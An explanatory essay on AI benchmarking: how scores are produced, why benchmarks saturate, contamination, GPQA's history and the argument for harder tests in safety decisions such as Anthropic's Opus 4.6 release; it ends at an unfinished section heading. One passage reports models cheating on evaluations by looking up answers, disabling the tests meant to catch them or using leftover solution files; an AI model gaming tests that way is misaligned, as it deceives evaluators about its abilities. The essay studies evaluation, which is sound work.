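# Why rising AI capabilities call for harder benchmarks, and what tests of isolated skill leave out

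## What a benchmark is and what its score is used to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each task or question in the set is an *item*. The practice took its modern form in the late 1980s. AI researchers had promised DARPA, the US defence research agency, that machines would translate languages or recognise objects within a few years, but they had not come close. The agency needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), its answer was to choose a concrete problem, publish data that anyone could use to build a solution, and score each entry on other data that the builders had not seen.

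Three claims about benchmarks need testing. The first is that benchmarks must get harder as AI systems improve. The second is that a system may succeed at isolated tasks, without the context and earlier work that surround them in a real job, and still be unable to complete a whole piece of work. The third is that the choices that go into a test change how fast AI appears to progress. Judging any of these claims requires knowing where a score comes from and what people infer from it.

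### The life of one item

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four possible answers. Specialists wrote the questions and tried each other's to confirm that they were hard for people trained in a different field.

An evaluator puts each item in a prompt with instructions, such as to end with the letter of the chosen answer. The evaluator also sets the *temperature*, a number that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. There is no standard prompt or temperature. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, lists four software libraries in *Why benchmarking is hard*, with four different prompts and temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When it tried several prompts and temperatures on one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test had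 so few questions that chance alone could explain this spread.

The prompt and settings are part of the *harness* (also called a scaffold), the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and budget during a test. The harness matters far more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, so an agent's score describes the model and harness together. In SWE-bench Verified, each item is a reported fault in a public software project, which the model has to fix by changing the code. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

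The model then takes the test. Because its output varies from run to run, careful evaluators repeat the test and average the results; Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Even so, two honest evaluators can get different scores. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on it for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not say which ones, since evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature.

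Next a *grader*, which may be a program, another AI model or a person, decides whether the answer counts. For GPQA Diamond, a short program looks for the chosen letter. For SWE-bench Verified, the program runs the project's own tests, and the repair passes if it fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, programs are cheap and repeatable but reject good answers in an unexpected form, AI graders can handle free text but need to be checked against human graders, and people are slow and expensive. In one customer service test, the grader failed Claude Opus 4.5 after it found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

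The choice of grader also affects which tests people build. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automatic grading draws evaluators towards abilities that a machine can score easily, whether or not those are the abilities they care about.

Last comes the average. If $s_i$ is 1 when the answer to item $i$ counts and 0 when it does not, the score over $n$ items is

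$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

A score of 80% on GPQA Diamond therefore means about 158 right answers out of 198. Judging whether that is good requires a comparison. Blind guessing gives 25%, but a more useful comparison is a *human baseline*: the result, or the working time, of people given the same items. Baselines cost money, especially for long items. METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI systems, pays programmers at least $50 an hour to work through its items. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour item would therefore cost at least $8,000. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with people.

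### From the score to the job

Almost everyone who looks at a score on those 198 questions wants to know what the system can do beyond them. They reason from "the system scored 80% on these items" to "it can do tasks like these", and then to "it can do the job", adding assumptions at each step.

Generalizing from these items to others of the same kind is mostly a matter of statistics. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the generalization: the items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be a random sample from a single population; and there must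 be enough of them. The number needed follows from the standard error, $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. For a score of 80% on 198 items, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so the true accuracy on questions of this kind plausibly lies between 74% and 86%.

Random sampling is the condition that benchmark makers most often neglect, and without it a score can apply to a much narrower range of tasks than it seems to. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling, while 27% chose at least some of their items for convenience. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Because it bans calculators, its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

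Claims about an ability, such as mathematical reasoning or common sense, rest on a larger assumption, because no one can measure an ability directly, as one measures height. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl set it out in 1955. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains its two core checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and more closely than scores on tests of different abilities. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any argument for construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

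Using tests designed for people raises a further doubt about what a model's score shows. *Position* (2025) argues that AI models do not behave in tests as theories of human testing assume, partly because small, harmless changes to an input can change their answers. A student who solves a problem will usually solve it again when it is reworded, but whether a model will do the same needs to be checked.

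Winograd schemas are the standard example of how a high benchmark score can mislead. Each schema is a pair of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small," "it" is the suitcase. The Metaculus forecasting question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) listed a score of 90% on a robust version of this test as one sign of general AI. Language models had already passed 90% on a standard set of schemas in November 2019. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that success on the schemas is not a proxy for common sense or intelligence. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to create the test.

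Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, disagreed with that verdict in a 2026 Epoch AI podcast. He argued that solving the schemas marked something important, the point at which people could more or less talk to a computer. His colleague Tom Adamczewski gave the result less weight, replying that if progress had stopped there, the world would not have changed much.

The same question applies to the last step, from tasks to a job. Burnham advises drawing conclusions only about tasks close to the benchmark's items. A model that does well on GPQA Diamond will answer other self-contained science questions at that level, and the benchmark was never meant to show more. Adamczewski accepts this but doubts that people can stop there, because no one can say exactly which tasks count as similar. If told in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, Adamczewski would have predicted far larger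 effects on the economy than followed. Lee suggests that this gap arises because benchmark items are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas a task at work often depends on other tasks and other people, and its goal may change along the way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into fixing its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

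Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, finds that studies on the same topic may not support one another even when each is sound. Suppose one study shows that a model answers legal questions well when it is given the relevant text. Another shows that a law firm's memos are accurate when a product built on that model drafts them and lawyers review them. Both concern "legal work", but the first result does not support the second because the studies test different objects under different conditions.

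Two steps in an argument can each be well supported even when the conclusion drawn from combining them is not. Vendors of legal research tools made this kind of leap when they relied on their products' design to advertise them as free of invented content. A later evaluation found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

### Ranking, tracking and ruling out

How much of this chain has to hold depends on what the score is for.

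The least demanding use of a benchmark score is to show a buyer or developer which of several systems is better. The ranking can hold even when the scores change a lot. When researchers collected new pictures for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, using the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse on them, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about how often a model will be right. A fair ranking needs the same grader for every system, and usually the same harness.

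To track progress over time, a benchmark must also keep its items and grading fixed for years while the systems change, and it must leave room for scores to rise. Once the best systems all score near the maximum possible score, which researchers call saturation, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

The hardest use of a benchmark score is to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power station's computers needs an upper bound, which is evidence that the model *cannot* do more than a stated amount. Low scores alone don't provide that evidence. Sociologists had the same problem in 2017, when 160 models competed to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben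 and Zezulka argue that this result would show that grades are unpredictable only if the models were varied enough, there was enough data, and the survey had recorded the things that matter.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that solves an item can solve it at least some of the time, unless it made a lucky guess or cheated. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science reports that models have cheated by looking up answers online, disabling the tests that would catch them, or finding a solution file left in the testing environment. An evaluator can often spot cheating by reading the record of the attempt.

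A failure has more possible causes, including faults in the item or its grader that have nothing to do with the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some items involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. If a leading model fails an item on every one of many attempts, Anthropic now treats the item as probably faulty.

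A low score may also mean that the token budget was too small. Evaluators cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and an agent that reaches the cap fails even if it could have finished the task with more. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *More compute, more capability* that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering items by about 25%. One simulated cyberattack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, however, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget, so a low score there is better evidence of a real limit.

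An evaluator who wants to show that a model lacks an ability has to show that the items are solvable, that the harness suits the model and that a larger budget would not change the result. The test must also include items that the model fails. In 2026 AISI had too few such items for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which solved nearly all of the longest items in one of its sets of hacking tasks on a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. The longest item takes a person 12 hours, and AISI could not determine how far beyond that the two models' abilities extend.

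## Saturation: when a test no longer separates the best systems

One of AISI's sets of hacking tasks was close to saturation in 2026, but researchers disagree about where saturation begins. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses two markers: the top score is above 90%, and the spread of scores among models from the same period shrinks towards zero. Some researchers count a benchmark as saturated once models match people.

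*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are also near the test's ceiling. If the scores are that close but still far below the ceiling, the paper calls it *stagnation*. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when developers find a new way to build models. Akhtar and Reuel's slides on the paper (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, as an example.

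This definition does not refer to human performance. Human baselines are often missing or unreliable, and models that all beat the human baseline can still get different scores, as they did for about a year on GPQA Diamond.

If a benchmark is valid, scores near its ceiling mean that the best models can do what it tests, which Akhtar and colleagues regard as good news. But saturation does not prove that models have mastered the task, because an average can hide a weakness that affects only a few items. A test with too few items will also make unequal models look equal. The ceiling itself may be below 100%, since some items have wrong answer keys.

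### Which items decide the order

Suppose systems A and B take the same test of $n$ items. If A alone solves $b$ of them and B alone solves $c$, the gap between their scores is

$$\hat{p}_A - \hat{p}_B = \frac{b - c}{n} .$$

When two systems take the same test, the items that both pass or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores. In a larger group, an item separates only the pairs in which one system passes it and the other fails. Ten systems make 45 pairs. An item that five of them pass separates 25 of those pairs, an item that nine pass separates 9, and an item that all ten pass or all ten fail separates none.

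If system A scores 95% on a 400-item test and system B scores 93%, A fails 20 items and B fails 28, so at least 352 items have no effect on their ranking. The strength of the evidence that A is better depends on whether they fail the same items. If they never do, 48 items separate them, of which A passes 28 and B passes 20. A fair coin tossed 48 times would give a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. If B also fails every item that A fails, only eight items separate them, and A passes all eight. Eight tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way only once in 128 tries. A leaderboard that lists only average scores can't show which case applies.

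Saturation usually lasts, because an item that every system solves is very unlikely to separate them later. Stagnation, where every system fails an item, can end as soon as one system improves. When every system solves an item, the pass marks are identical, but the written records of their work can still reveal differences. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that an AI judge could compare these records and predict results on harder items, with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that gave every model the average ability of earlier models. In four of ten earlier tests in maths and science, the method did no better than that baseline.

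### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues quantify saturation by taking the five best scores on a benchmark, from $s_1$ down to $s_5$, and comparing the gap between the first and fifth with the gap that chance could produce.

They start from the standard error, but replace the number of items $n$ with a smaller "effective" number:

$$\mathrm{SE}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5 .$$

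The benchmarks in their study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full $n$, the largest would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated. The standard error of the gap combines the errors of the two scores:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}} .$$

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised gap $R$, and a last step turns $R$ into an index $S$ between 0 and 1:

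$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2} .$$

When the gap is small compared with the noise, $R$ is near 0 and $S$ is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when $S$ is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9 and very high above that.

Suppose that the best of five systems scores 95% on a 400-item test and the fifth scores 93%. The result depends heavily on $\alpha$:

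| $\alpha$ | Effective items | $\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta}$ (points) | $R$ | $S$ | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33.6 | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7.5 | 0.27 | 0.93 | Very high |
| 1 | 400 | 1.7 | 1.19 | 0.24 | Low |

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary formula, which is right if the choice of items is the only source of random variation. It is reasonable to allow for more noise, because leaderboards mix results from different prompts and harnesses. But $\alpha = 0.5$ multiplies the standard error by the fourth root of $n$, which is about 3 for a test of 100 items and 10 for a test of 10,000. There is no obvious reason why the noise from different prompts and harnesses would follow that pattern. Akhtar and colleagues present 0.5 as a compromise and do not derive it from a model of the noise.

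They checked how much their settings matter. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 hardly changed the order of their 60 benchmarks (rank correlation 0.92), but left only 18.3% in the same bin. Changing it to 0 gave a correlation of 0.88 and left 23.3% in the same bin. Even comparing the first system with the third instead of the fifth moved more than half of the benchmarks to another bin.

Akhtar and colleagues reply that most of the moves were between neighbouring bins. Some were much larger. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five problems. The index is 0.92 with $\alpha = 0.5$ but 0.14 with $\alpha = 1$. It would be odd to call that benchmark barely saturated, so the ordinary formula doesn't solve the problem either. The index is better suited to ranking benchmarks than to counting how many are saturated.

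The labels also fit poorly with the study's own test of whether a gap is real. At the usual 95% confidence level, that test requires $R$ to exceed 1.96, which corresponds to an $S$ below about 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is labeled as having low saturation because its $S$ is 0.22, but its $R$ is only 1.23, so the difference between the first and fifth models is not statistically significant at that level.

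More fundamentally, the index measures only half of the definition. The true ceiling of a benchmark is rarely known, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead, which puts the best models close to the "ceiling" by construction. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an $S$ of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79%. The study treats this as stagnation, but LiveBench still falls in the "very high saturation" bin.

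*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since applied the index to seven writing benchmarks. AI judges often score writing, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that such scores need a different estimate of uncertainty.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 to choose their benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a reasonably current leaderboard, then added widely cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties such as each benchmark's age, language and answer format.

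Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were in the top bin. A larger $\alpha$ always lowers $S$, so with the ordinary formula the count would have been smaller. The study then tested six common ideas about what makes a benchmark last:

| Expected to slow saturation | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping items private | 4 private, 56 public | No meaningful difference |
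| Using several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Less saturated, but also 16 months younger on average |
| Having people write the items | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert-written tests less saturated at similar ages; synthetic ones too recent to judge |
| Asking for free-form answers | 31 free-form, 28 closed | No meaningful difference |
| Being new and little used | Ages from 1 to 114 months | Older tests more saturated; citations not significant after allowing for age |
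| Avoiding templates | 46 without, 14 with | No significant difference |

The study's main explanation for saturation is a benchmark's age, but the evidence for age alone is weak. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figure for the newer benchmarks also shows that many tests saturate within two years.

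In a regression that considered all the properties together, age and the number of items had more consistent effects, with larger tests less saturated. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, because if two tests have the same scores, the one with more items always gets the lower $S$. Larger tests do separate models better, but the regression can't show by how much.

Age is also hard to separate from who wrote the items. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average than the expert-written ones, so they had more time to saturate and may also have been easier from the start. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked items, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9.

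Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores gradually converge because developers repeatedly tune their models against the same fixed test. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. The scores may have converged simply because people wrote the older tests for weaker models.

The five best scores on an old benchmark's leaderboard may not belong to the five best models, because some developers stop reporting results on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report results on MATH-500 or MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It warns against treating a missing score as proof of saturation, since a developer may also leave out a benchmark to save money or to make its model look better.

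### Contamination and private items

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on web text, and many benchmarks are freely available online. A model may then give the right answer from memory. Akhtar and colleagues cite two studies of the problem. Balloccu and colleagues found that users and researchers had exposed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Deng and colleagues removed parts of real test questions, and GPT-4 and Claude filled the gaps with suspicious accuracy.

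When many models have seen a benchmark's items in training, this contamination raises all their scores towards the maximum, so the benchmark can saturate without a matching gain in ability. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* attributes the saturation of reasoning tests partly to better models and partly to contamination, since many of the tests have probably entered the training data. Contamination can also distort scores on a benchmark that isn't yet saturated. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark's source projects a model had seen in training.

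Benchmark makers therefore often keep their items private. In this sample, private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four benchmarks were private. Each one changes the private group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit from keeping items private.

Secrecy is also likely to have limits. Akhtar and colleagues argue that once developers know a test's general style, they can train on similar problems without seeing its items. Secrecy makes a high score more believable, but a private test still has a maximum score, which models will reach if they become good enough at the task. The study's advice not to rely on secrecy alone is therefore sound, even though its sample is too small to show that secrecy has no effect.

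Replacing items regularly has similar limits. LiveCodeBench, which draws on newly published programming problems, has an $S$ of 0.77, and LiveBench's is higher. Akhtar and colleagues still recommend regular updates, which reduce the chance that a model has seen the items. But these two cases suggest that new items must also be harder or more numerous to separate the best models.

### The life of GPQA

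GPQA, a carefully made test, went from very hard to saturated in about two years. When it came out in November 2023, the best model in its paper, GPT-4, scored 38.8%. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates score 65%, while skilled people from other fields score 34% even with web access. The expert figure is a rough guide at best for the 198 Diamond questions, because GPQA's makers chose questions that their expert checkers had answered correctly.

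Vals AI, a company that tests models, has a *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard that covers almost the whole period with the same prompts. GPT-3.5 scored 31%, not far above blind guessing, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50%. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, later scored 73%. That was above the expert figure, but the benchmark still had plenty of room to separate later models.

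In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham points out that o1 completely saturated some maths benchmarks. GPQA lasted longer, which he attributes to the effort its makers put into it.

Scores kept rising through 2025. On the Vals AI leaderboard, o3 reached 84%, GPT-5 86% and Grok 4 88%, and in November Gemini 3 Pro reached 92%. The test has only 198 questions, so differences of a few points were already hard to interpret. Epoch AI measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points, so Epoch could not distinguish its result from the 86.4% the model's developer had reported.

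Burnham dates GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) was calling it "clearly saturated". Vals AI has since stopped running it on new models.

The saturation index would have signalled saturation too early on GPQA Diamond. In the data that Akhtar and colleagues collected, the top five scores ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%. With 198 items, those scores give an $S$ of 0.88, close to the top bin. (The study mistakenly lists 564 items, which would make $S$ 0.80.) By September 2026, the best score had risen about eight points, and the top five on the Vals AI leaderboard ranged from 93.9% to 95.5%, which gives an $S$ of 0.97. The index rose by less than 0.1 while the best score closed most of its remaining gap to 100%.

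Those five models are only three questions apart. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.4% with Vals AI and 95.3% with Artificial Analysis, so changing the evaluator can shift a score by more than half the gap between first and fifth. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Gemini 3.8 Flash is two questions ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which costs 13 times as much per token.

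## The argument for harder benchmarks and the objections to it

When a benchmark saturates, a buyer loses one way of choosing between models that are probably all good enough. A developer or government deciding whether a model is safe to release may lose much more, because that decision can depend on what the model is unable to do. The main argument for harder benchmarks concerns such decisions:

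1. Decisions about releasing AI systems, and about the safeguards they need, depend on knowing what the systems cannot do.
2. A test that a system passes puts no upper bound on its ability.
3. AI systems are outgrowing the existing tests.
4. Other kinds of evidence cannot fully take the place of tests.
5. Therefore, the people who make these decisions need harder tests.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

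Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with increasingly strict safeguards. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic would call for ASL-4. The company had to rule out that ability before it could release Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026.

Anthropic had set thresholds for this purpose on a group of benchmark tasks. A model that can't manage such tasks could hardly do a researcher's job, so a low score rules the ability out. A high score proves little, because the job involves much more. These tests are practical because they are easier than the job, but for the same reason a model can pass them long before it can do the job.

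According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model had "roughly reached" the thresholds. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in the same document that the model had saturated most of its automated evaluations and that these no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 autonomy. In one test of speeding up code, an experimental harness achieved a 427-fold speedup, when a 300-fold speedup already represented about 40 hours of expert work.

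Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of how Opus 4.6 handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

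METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this survey. One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. The other fifteen respondents said only that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and the survey's opening lines told staff that it would be a main input to the ASL-4 decision. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. The staff estimates quoted in The Memo give some reason for that doubt, since they range from a 30% to a 700% gain in productivity.

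METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based that view largely on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Evidence from public use isn't available when a developer decides whether to release a model, so a developer in Anthropic's position would have had to rely on the tests.

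The episode supports the first two premises, but it also shows a way around the first. When Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that exceeded Opus 4.5, and to meet the standard required at the higher capability level. It wanted to keep compliance from depending on a difficult and subjective judgment of ability. Knowing what a system cannot do matters most to a developer that wants to leave out a safeguard, because one that applies the stricter safeguards anyway doesn't need to prove that they are unnecessary.

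Simple arithmetic shows why passing a test gives no upper bound, and why even a failed test may give only a loose one. Suppose a model fails all $n$ items of some kind. If its true success rate on such items were $p$, it would fail all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

A model that fails all ten items on a test could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. If it fails all fifty items on a longer test, that upper limit falls to 6%. These figures assume that the items are independent and representative, and that the harness and token budget suit the model. Each item the model passes raises the limit, which reaches 100% when it passes them all.

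### Are systems outgrowing their tests?

Akhtar and colleagues found that many benchmarks saturate within two years, and tests designed to find the limits of the best models have had a similar problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on its ability. The model still made visible mistakes. It sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. But METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

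Models still fail some tests, though. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Owen (2026) answers the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with an early "No", based on a new benchmark called InnovationEval. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its composite index, which combines scores on several benchmarks into a single number.

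The third premise is therefore well supported for self-contained tasks that a program can grade, but weaker for open-ended work that calls for judgment. This affects what "harder" should mean in the conclusion. Making a puzzle harder until every model fails it would spread the scores out again, but failing it would set a useful upper bound only if anyone able to do the job could also solve the puzzle.

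The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for a related problem: performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Making tests harder won't close that gap by itself, because even an extremely hard test can leave out what makes a job difficult.

### What a saturated test can still measure

Greg Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He thinks even a benchmark that models saturate on release day is valuable, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. People learn that AI can now do this kind of task, which they may not have known when work on the benchmark began.

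In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed case against retiring saturated tests. They returned to the most difficult level of CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research. By reading records of the agents' work, they found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. Many of these faults had been hard to find earlier because weaker agents seldom reached them. The repaired version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, including 10 new ones.

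The repairs didn't undo the saturation. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and several others solved 38. But agents with almost the same accuracy differed in other ways:

| What the study measured | Finding |
|---|---|
| Cost | GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than GPT-5.4 on its high reasoning setting, with the same accuracy of 97.4% |
| Harness | GPT-5.4 on its medium setting solved 94.9% of tasks in one harness and 51.3% in another |
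| Pattern of failures | Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two harnesses, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks |
| Self-assessment | Across repeated runs of five agents, the average success rate was 93%, but the agents' average stated confidence was 32.1% |

The agents' confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing their successes from their failures, so users could not rely on it to choose which answers to check. The accuracy score would not have revealed this. The study also measured reliability by running each of the five agents five more times. The more accurate agents gave more consistent results, though five agents are too few to establish a general pattern.

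These results are a good reason to keep using CORE-Bench v1.1 when choosing an agent for this work, but they don't weaken the argument about upper bounds. Even if an agent can reproduce a paper cheaply, or does so every time, a developer can't tell from that whether it could carry out the research itself. Burnham's point has the same limit, because people learn more from a saturated benchmark about what AI can do, while a decision to leave out a safeguard depends on what it can't do.

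### Cost and shelf life

Suppose an organisation wants 50 new tasks that would each take a skilled person 32 hours, and wants two people to complete each one so that it has a human baseline. The baselines alone would take

$$50 \times 2 \times 32 = 3{,}200 \text{ hours},$$

or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. At the $50 an hour that METR pays as a minimum, this would cost $160,000, before anyone had paid for designing the tasks or for attempts that people abandon. Specialists may cost far more. METR paid developers $150 an hour in an earlier trial of AI tools, a rate that would bring the bill to $480,000. When it cut the rate to $50 for a later trial, it came to believe that the lower pay had affected who took part, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Cheap baselines may therefore measure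 different people.

The working time needed rises in proportion to the length of the tasks. With 160-hour tasks, the same plan would need 16,000 hours, and each measurement would take one person four weeks of full-time work. A developer could hire more people to run the baselines in parallel, but each baseline would still take four weeks.

Models may also saturate a harder benchmark before it is finished. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI designed MirrorCode to be a very hard benchmark. It requires a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Models saturated many of the tasks from the project's early phase while he was still working on it.

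Burnham and Adamczewski both think the expense can be worthwhile. Adamczewski argues that knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, and that a benchmark would be worth a great deal if it were the only one not yet saturated. Burnham suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. To reduce the risk of wasted work, he would release a few of the hardest items early and abandon the project if models solved them.

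AI can also help to build the tests. Adamczewski guesses that it doubles the speed of the work, but admits that people estimate such effects badly. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved mathematics, Burnham finds that the bottleneck is thinking of suitable problems, which AI doesn't do well. METR likewise failed to get a useful evaluation from any model. For now, AI seems to save more time on programming than on deciding what to test.

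Human baselines are also not always necessary for an upper bound. If every model fails a task that is known to be solvable, that sets a limit even if nobody has timed a person doing it. MirrorCode, for example, uses programs that already exist, so people have evidently written them, though Adamczewski's figures for how long the tasks would take a person are only guesses. Without baselines, however, there is no reliable way to express the limit in terms of human work, which matters when a policy sets its threshold at the ability to do a particular person's job.

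The cost objection is therefore a reason for developers to choose fewer, better-aimed tests. It doesn't show that upper bounds are unnecessary, but it does mean there may be periods when nobody has one.

### Uplift studies, expert judgment and outside auditors

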